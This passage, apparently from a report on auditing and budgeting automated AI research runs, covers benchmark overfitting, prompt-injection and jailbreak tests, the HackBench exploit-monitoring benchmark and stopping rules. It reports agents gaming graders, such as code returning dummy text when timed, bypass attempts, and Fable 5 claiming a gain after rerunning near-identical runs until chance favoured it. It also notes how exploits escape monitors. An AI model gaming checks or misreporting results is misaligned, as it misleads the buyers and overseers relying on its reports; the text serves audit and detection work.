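The breadth of the visible score probably explains much of this success. Each team had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. When the researchers let a team optimize a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads, its best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. On two related benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.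 Three teams that each optimized a single test of jailbreak resistance also had almost no average gain on the tests they had not seen. A buyer who wants a general improvement should therefore add more datasets to the visible score before the search begins.

The final gains on the leaderboard may also matter less than they appear to. On prompt injection, untrained models scored 8.7 in the simulated conversations, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered the score to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. On deception, the winner did no better than the middle method. The researchers checked only four methods for each kind of misbehavior, so they treat this as an open question.

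The audit was weak at finding side effects. It rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities, but the tests had only 200 or 300 questions each and could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points, so passing ruled out only larger drops. Every method passed, even though the ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them.

### Finding the change that matters

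Testing the classifier without each change in turn requires five new versions. Training each version eight times takes 20 GPU-hours in total. The company can list the versions before it sees any results, so testing them on the hidden photographs adds little risk of overfitting to those photographs.

If removing the cropped training pictures shrinks the gain from five points to one, and removing any one of the other changes barely affects it, the company can keep the cropping and drop the rest. But removing one change at a time can understate the effects of changes that overlap. If cropping and mirroring improve the network in much the same way, removing either one may reduce the gain by half a point, while removing both reduces it by four. Adding each change to the old version by itself would reveal this and take another 20 GPU-hours.

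If most of the gain comes from a change that shouldn't affect accuracy, such as a new way of loading files, the company also knows which part of the trajectory to read first in the next step.

### HackBench and the difficulty of reading long runs

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, which measures how well language models find exploits in the records of research runs. Its 169 records, drawn from 13 machine-learning tasks, all contain an exploit. In 41, the research agent came up with the exploit itself. In the other 128, a language model inserted exploits into real runs and adjusted the later outputs to match. In one example, a program meant to generate text quickly would return dummy text whenever it was being timed.

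The typical trajectory has 264 commands and over a million characters, and the median number of exploiting commands is one. The monitor has to identify exactly which commands these are. This is harder than deciding whether a run looks suspicious, but an auditor needs to know the exact commands to remove the exploit and measure what remains.

HackBench scores the answers with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged commands that really are exploits, and recall is the share of exploits that the monitor flagged. With P for precision and R for recall,

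F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If one of a run's 264 commands is an exploit and the monitor flags it along with one legitimate command, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. Flagging all 264 commands would also give 100% recall, but F1 would be below 1%.

The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an average precision of 69.7%, recall of 72.6% and F1 of 64.9%. F1 is lower than both precision and recall because HackBench calculates it for each run before averaging. Six of the eight models scored below 53%, and the lowest scored 32%. Since every run contains an exploit, these figures don't show how often a monitor would flag an exploit in a run that has none.

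Long runs are harder to audit, partly because they produce more false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags one innocent command in a thousand. It will raise at least one false alarm in 23% of honest runs with 264 commands, and in 93% of runs ten times as long. Someone has to investigate each alarm. An exploit can also consist of several steps far apart, each of which looks like ordinary work, and detecting it requires understanding the task well enough to see what the steps achieve together.

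*BenchShield* (2026) analyzed 419 exploit attempts and found that they typically came in the middle of a run, after a period of legitimate work, so checking only the beginning and end can miss them. The agents' own logs almost never showed whether an attempt had affected the score. The company should therefore keep the grader's records as well as the agent's.

Even a perfect reader would find only what the agent recorded. *SWE-Marathon* found clear attempts to bypass the grader in 132 submissions from 1,300 runs, and describes its rates as lower bounds because some exploits leave no trace. Anthropic believes its monitor caught most of the cheating in the misbehavior experiment, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

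### Strict audits and unusual methods

The final step is to ask whether anyone would want to use the change, as METR did when it showed its agents' work to the speedrun's maintainer. Ordinary users can also notice problems that tests miss, as the voters in RSI Arena did when a model's answers were too short. But experts have habits and preferences, so an audit could reject methods because they are strange.

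How unusual a method looks is a poor guide to whether it will hold up. Wen and colleagues say their agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. One method kept only the training examples whose labels matched the strong model's internal grouping of similar texts. The researchers called this idea "alien", but it closed 0.75 of the gap on the chat data. Chen and colleagues ran two searches that accepted only surprising methods. In simulated conversations, the winner for power seeking was much safer than the one from an ordinary search, but the winner for sycophancy was worse than its ordinary counterpart.

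The purpose of a task helps determine whether a method is a real improvement or an exploit. In Wen and colleagues' coding task, agents had to predict whether programs were correct, and some of them simply ran the programs. The researchers disqualified this because they wanted to learn how a weak model can teach a strong one. A company that only needed to know which programs worked would have welcomed the same method.

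The company should write down its purpose and rules before the search starts. For the classifier, the rules could allow any public data and any training method, forbid using test photographs or larger models, and limit the time taken to classify a photograph. They should also specify the number of fresh runs in the audit, the gain required on the hidden photographs, and how much of that gain must remain on a named new dataset. If the company will only ever classify one kind of photograph, a narrow method is acceptable and the rules can leave out the new dataset. Chen and colleagues had a monitor check each method against similar rules before training began, so that agents didn't waste compute on methods the audit would reject.

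The company should run more tests on an unusual method that breaks no rule, rather than reject it. If an expert thinks the method is brittle, the company can change the target accuracy or the dataset slightly and see whether the gain survives. Even carefully written rules won't cover every case. A reviewer can decide the remaining cases from a description of the method, without knowing how many points it gained, and the company can add each decision to the rules for the next run.

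A strict statistical threshold can also reject good methods. Suppose the company requires a measured gain of at least two points and its measurements have a standard error of one point. A method that really adds two points will fail half the time, and one that adds three will fail about one time in six. Quadrupling the number of fresh runs would halve the standard error and cut the three-point method's failure rate to about 2%. Until the company has done those runs, it should record a method that falls short as unconfirmed, separate from those rejected for cheating.

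## Deciding when to stop spending

A buyer deciding whether to keep paying has to estimate what the next dollar will bring. That estimate has to start from audited gains, because an audit establishes how much of a past gain was real. In InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, two agents each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new post-training technique. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Fable 5 claimed an improvement after rerunning near-identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Its technique had no real benefit, so a buyer who extended the run because of the reported gain would have wasted the money.

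### When the next dollar stops paying

Suppose audited progress is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic budget axis, so that each doubling of the budget B adds a percent. One more dollar then adds a/(B ln 2) percent. If 1% is worth v dollars, the next dollar stops paying for itself at

B* = va / ln 2.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that people need about $2,500 for a 1% speedup. An agent that adds 0.3% per doubling of spending should stop at about $1,080, because beyond that point further speedup costs more from the agent than from people. If only 60% of the agent's gains survive review, its true rate is 0.18% per doubling and it should stop at about $650.

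These rates are realistic. METR's figures imply that Opus 4.8 gained about 0.25% per doubling between $120 and $3,300, before the maintainer rejected any changes. That puts its stopping point at about $900, far below its expenditure horizon of $3,300.

The value of v should be the lower of what a 1% improvement is worth to the buyer and what it would cost to get the same improvement another way. A company that would save $10,000 from a 1% speedup should set v to $2,500 if it could hire people to achieve the same speedup for that amount.

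Someone who has to commit to a whole doubling at once should stop a little earlier. Going from $500 to $1,000 costs $500 and brings a 0.3% gain worth $750, but going from $1,000 to $2,000 costs $1,000 for the same gain. A doubling is worth more than it costs only if spending so far is below va, which here is $750.

The estimate of the stopping point, B*, is only as certain as the estimated gain per doubling of the budget. In the budget experiment with the image classifier, accuracy rose by 0.98 points per doubling, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 1.6. A GPU-day costs about $134, at $3.49 per GPU-hour plus $50 a day of model credit. If a point of accuracy is worth $1,000 to the company, B* is estimated at about 11 GPU-days, with an interval from 4 to 17.

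Moderate errors don't cost much. On a logarithmic curve, stopping at half of B* loses value equal to 19% of B*, and spending twice B* loses 31%. With a B* of $1,080, these losses are about $210 and $330. A buyer who is unsure should therefore lean toward the smaller budget.

### Whether to try one more idea

The formula sets a budget for a whole run, but the question during the run is usually whether one more idea is worth testing. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a version of this problem in which a searcher wants the best of several options, each with its own examination cost and range of possible rewards.

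Weitzman's rule gives each option a reservation price, the result z at which a searcher who already had it would just break even by trying the option. If the option costs c and its unknown gain is x, then z solves

c = v · E[max(x − z, 0)].

The searcher tries the option with the highest reservation price first and stops once the best result so far beats every remaining reservation price. Another trial is justified only while the expected improvement over the current best is worth more than the resources the trial would use.

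Suppose the true gains from new ideas follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so half of the ideas make things worse. The table shows how much one more trial is worth if a 1% gain is worth $2,500, under two assumptions about how much the gains vary.

| Best true gain so far | Standard deviation of 0.5% | Standard deviation of 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $499 | $249 |
| 0.5% | $104 | $5 |
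| 1% | $11 | less than one cent |

If the gains from ideas have a standard deviation of 0.5% and each trial costs $50 in tokens, GPU time and checking, the search should continue until the best gain reaches about 0.68%.

When to stop depends heavily on how much the remaining ideas vary, which nobody knows at the start. With 0.5% already gained, halving the standard deviation cuts the value of another trial from $104 to $5. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that when the searcher is still learning how good the options are, a rule based on reservation prices remains optimal for a large class of learning rules. After several disappointing trials, the buyer should lower the estimated spread and recalculate.

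When luck inflates the gains per doubling, the budget formula makes B* too high and the buyer spends too much. Luck has the opposite effect on this rule. If the best version appears to gain 1% but really gains 0.5%, the buyer will value the next trial at $11 instead of $104 and may stop too soon.

Weitzman's rule also favors risky ideas more than a comparison of averages would. Suppose an agent can adjust a setting for $20 with a guaranteed 0.2% gain, or test a new optimizer for $100 with a 10% chance of a 1.5% gain. The optimizer's average gain is lower, at 0.15%, but its reservation price is 1.1%, compared with 0.19% for the setting, so the agent should try the optimizer first. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of research on Weitzman's problem, explains a similar case.

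An agent that starts with the setting should then test the optimizer, whether or not the setting helps. An agent that starts with the optimizer can skip the setting if the optimizer works, which saves $2 on average. The expensive mistake is to stop after adjusting the setting, which lowers the expected profit from $707 to $480. Agents that only tune settings may be making this mistake.

The rule assumes that the searcher can keep only one option, as when choosing between rival optimizers. But many improvements to a training program can be combined, so a 0.2% saving is worth the same $500 whether or not the agent has already found one of 1.5%. The agent should then stop when each remaining idea is too small or too unlikely to work to justify its own cost.

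### Matching the evidence to a response

A buyer has good reason to stop or change course if, over several runs, the audited gains from each doubling of compute are worth less than the doubling costs. The same is true if hidden scores stay flat while visible scores rise, or if a growing share of accepted gains fails the audit. Each sign calls for a different response, because spending more on compute won't fix a bad grader, and improving the grader won't help if the agent has run out of ideas.

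| What the buyer observes | Likely reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Audited gains per doubling stay below their cost in several runs | The agent has found most of what it can find | Stop |
| One run stalls while others with the same budget keep improving | A bad early choice or a cluttered history | Restart from the last audited version |
| Audited results differ widely between runs | Early choices decide how far a run gets | Run several in parallel |
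| All runs stall below a result that another model reaches | The model is the limit | Change the model |
| Hidden scores stay flat while visible scores rise | The search is fitting or exploiting the grader | Repair the grader before spending more |
| More and more accepted gains fail the audit | Real gains have shrunk below the noise, or exploits have spread | Add repeats if fresh seeds expose the failures, and repair the grader if hidden data does |
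| The agent keeps refining one approach | Its range of ideas is too narrow | Hand over to people, at least for the choice of direction |

A falling survival rate can justify stopping even if visible gains haven't slowed. In the speedrun example, with visible gains of 0.3% per doubling, the stopping point is $650 if 60% of the gains survive. If only 30% of recent gains survive, the stopping point falls to about $325, and a run that has already spent $500 should end. The buyer should therefore calculate the survival rate from recent changes, because an average over the whole run includes the easy early ones.

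The choice between one long run and several parallel ones depends on how the gain per doubling of compute compares with the variation between runs. A single $1,000 run will finish ahead of a $500 run by *a*, the average gain per doubling. Two $500 runs cost the same as the single run. If their true results have a standard deviation of σ, the better one will on average finish 0.56σ ahead of a typical $500 run, so two runs are the better choice when σ is more than about 1.8*a*. If *a* is 0.3%, σ must be above 0.53%. This calculation assumes that results are normally distributed and that an audit can identify the better run.

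Changing the model can save more than any adjustment to the budget. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a language model fine-tuning script, with help from either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, the newer model saved about $540 of a person's time. People led the work, so the saving for a fully autonomous run could be larger or smaller.

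The pilot also suggests that a team can hand some of the work to people and still use agents. If the agent is stuck on one approach, a person can choose a new direction and let the agent carry it out, as in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, where a single instruction to change strategy improved the results. Handing over all the work makes sense when people can make the next improvement more cheaply than an agent working under their direction.

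### Plateaus that are not real

A flat stretch is evidence for stopping only if the agent could still have found an improvement and recognized it. Several faults can produce the same flat curve.

An agent may have quit early, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did when it ended its RSI Arena run at hour 12 with almost all its GPU time unused. An agent can also abandon a good idea too soon. In InnovationEval, Owen and Bye had agents try to match the gains from SDPO, a published training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper, tried to implement the technique and gave up after several negative experiments. SDPO had worked for its inventors, so the trouble was probably in the implementation. A buyer who saw only the failed experiments might have concluded that the idea was bad.

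Engineering faults can hold back every candidate at once. In RSIGym, a faulty data format kept all nine versions of Opus 5's model at very low scores. Further training on that data would have used more compute without raising the scores.

A third possible cause is that the run's history has filled the model's context window (the text it can process at once). This may be why the ResearchGym agent stalled. The remedy is to start a new session with the best code and a short summary of what worked and what failed. If progress resumes, the agent had not run out of ideas.

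Progress sometimes comes in steps even when the agent is working well, as it did in the speedrun during 2025. Suppose improvements arrive at random, once every ten days on average. The chance of seeing none is 37% over the next ten days, 14% over 20 and 5% over 30. Ten days without improvement are therefore weak evidence that progress has ended. A month without improvement is much stronger evidence, but the buyer still has to decide whether the next step would be worth the wait.

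A known improvement can help tell these cases apart. Before the run, the company could set aside a change it knows will raise the classifier's accuracy, such as training on mirrored photographs. If the agent seems stuck, the company applies the change itself and runs it through the agent's training and scoring programs. If the score doesn't rise, the fault is in those programs. If it does rise, the company can describe the change to the agent and see whether the agent can carry it out.

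Epoch ran a similar check by giving Fable 5 the full SDPO paper. The agent still did not match the paper's result, so its earlier failure was not only due to a lack of ideas. A larger budget for brainstorming would not have solved the problem.

### Checking progress without stopping by accident

Even a run that is still improving will look flat at some point if the buyer checks it often enough. Suppose an agent's true gain between checks is one point, but each measured gain has a standard error of one point. Any single check has a 16% chance of showing no gain. Over ten checks with independent errors, a buyer who stops at the first check showing no gain has an 82% chance of ending the run while it is still improving. Waiting for two such checks in a row reduces that chance to 18%.

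It is better to check less often and measure more carefully. A simple sequential rule, for up to five checks, works as follows:

1. Before the run, choose the budgets at which to check, each twice the last, and a maximum budget. For the speedrun, these could be checks at $125, $250, $500, $1,000 and $2,000, and a maximum of $4,000.
2. At each check, measure the audited gain g from the last doubling and its standard error s.
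3. Calculate the gain that the next doubling would need in order to pay for itself, which is B/v.
4. Stop if g + 2.33s is less than B/v. Otherwise continue, or measure g more precisely.

Using 2.33 limits the chance of error at each check to 1%. Over five checks, the chance of stopping a run whose last doubling really met the required gain is at most 5%, even if the errors at different checks are related.

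Suppose the agent has spent $1,000 and the last doubling seems to have cut training time by 0.1%. The next doubling must cut it by 0.4% to be worth buying. If single timings have a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, timing the old and new versions eight times each gives a standard error of about 0.18% of the 85.56-second record. The upper limit on the last doubling's improvement is then 0.51%, which is above 0.4% and so too high to justify stopping. Timing each version 32 times cuts the standard error to 0.09% and the upper limit to 0.31%, so the buyer can stop. Those 64 training runs cost about $42, compared with $1,000 for another doubling.

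Runs of the same agent also vary, beyond timing noise, and one might stall while another is still making progress. A buyer with several runs should average their gains and calculate s from how much those gains differ. With only five runs, s is itself uncertain, so 3.75 should replace 2.33.

The rule is designed to be slow to stop a run, so the maximum budget matters. A buyer who worries more about overspending can allow a 4% chance of error at each check, which replaces 2.33 with 1.75 and raises the total risk of a mistaken stop to as much as 20%. This may often be the better choice, since stopping somewhat early does little harm.

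### From benchmark budgets to laboratory budgets

Each percent saved is worth much more to a large AI laboratory. If a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on training, a 1% saving is worth $10 million a year. With gains of 0.3% per doubling, B* is about $4.3 million, or 4,000 times the speedrun figure.

Reaching that budget from $1,080 takes 12 doublings, and almost nine of them lie beyond METR's longest runs, which ended at $10,000. Opus 4.8's gains had already slowed to roughly 0.1% per doubling after the first $3,300, though this was a single run. The formula gives the right budget only if gains continue at the assumed rate, and small experiments can't establish that. Over 12 doublings, the image classifier's interval of 0.35 to 1.6 points per doubling becomes a total gain of 4 to 19 points, but a classifier with 85% accuracy can gain at most 15.

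Rare exploits also become a problem at this scale. A flaw that affects one attempt in 100,000 will almost never appear in a pilot run of 100 attempts, but it has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 400,000 independent attempts.

Larger benchmarks will close part of the gap. OpenRSI, a project to build tests for agents that develop AI models, has previewed tasks that take 5,815 to 20,864 H100 GPU-hours per run. At $3.49 per GPU-hour, a run would cost about $20,000 to $73,000. The largest task would use seven times the GPU time of InnovationEval, which is fewer than three doublings.

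The kind of work may matter more than the number of doublings. Most of the returns curves measured so far come from tasks where an agent improves an existing program against a clear score. InnovationEval required a new method, and 3,000 GPU-hours produced very little. By a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO. Its method also slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and counted only the changes the task's rules allowed, the figure fell to 15%. InnovationEval tested only one innovation, and newer agents may do better on others. Still, a laboratory shouldn't assume that an agent with steady returns from tuning will get the same returns from inventing methods.

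For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The main estimate, as summarized in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and is 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

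*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is the most relevant finding for a buyer deciding on a budget, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it or see which resources METR considered.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR could still share its broad conclusions about risk, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is good evidence that large-scale research with AI can keep producing worthwhile results, but much weaker evidence for any particular returns curve, because people, models and computing resources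 at Anthropic all changed together.

How much of the acceleration came from computing resources is in dispute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the compute used for experiments, and argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Counting this growth would cut AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli illustrates the argument with a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

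software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45,

where labor includes the work of both people and AI, though the conclusion doesn't depend on this exact equation. Doubling only the labor raises the rate of progress by 46%, and doubling only the compute raises it by 37%. Doubling both doubles the rate. If the model is roughly right, a laboratory that adds agents without adding GPUs will get disappointing returns and may mistake the shortage of GPUs for a limit of its agents. The exponents are assumptions about a whole company, and the right mix for a single research agent could be quite different.

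A laboratory can rely less on these estimates by doubling the budget one step at a time. Before each doubling, it should write down the audited gain it expects, and afterward compare that prediction with the result. It should also test the best changes on larger models as it goes, since a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The early doublings use little compute, but each one uses as much as everything before it, so a laboratory that recognizes a poor return one step sooner halves its total compute use.
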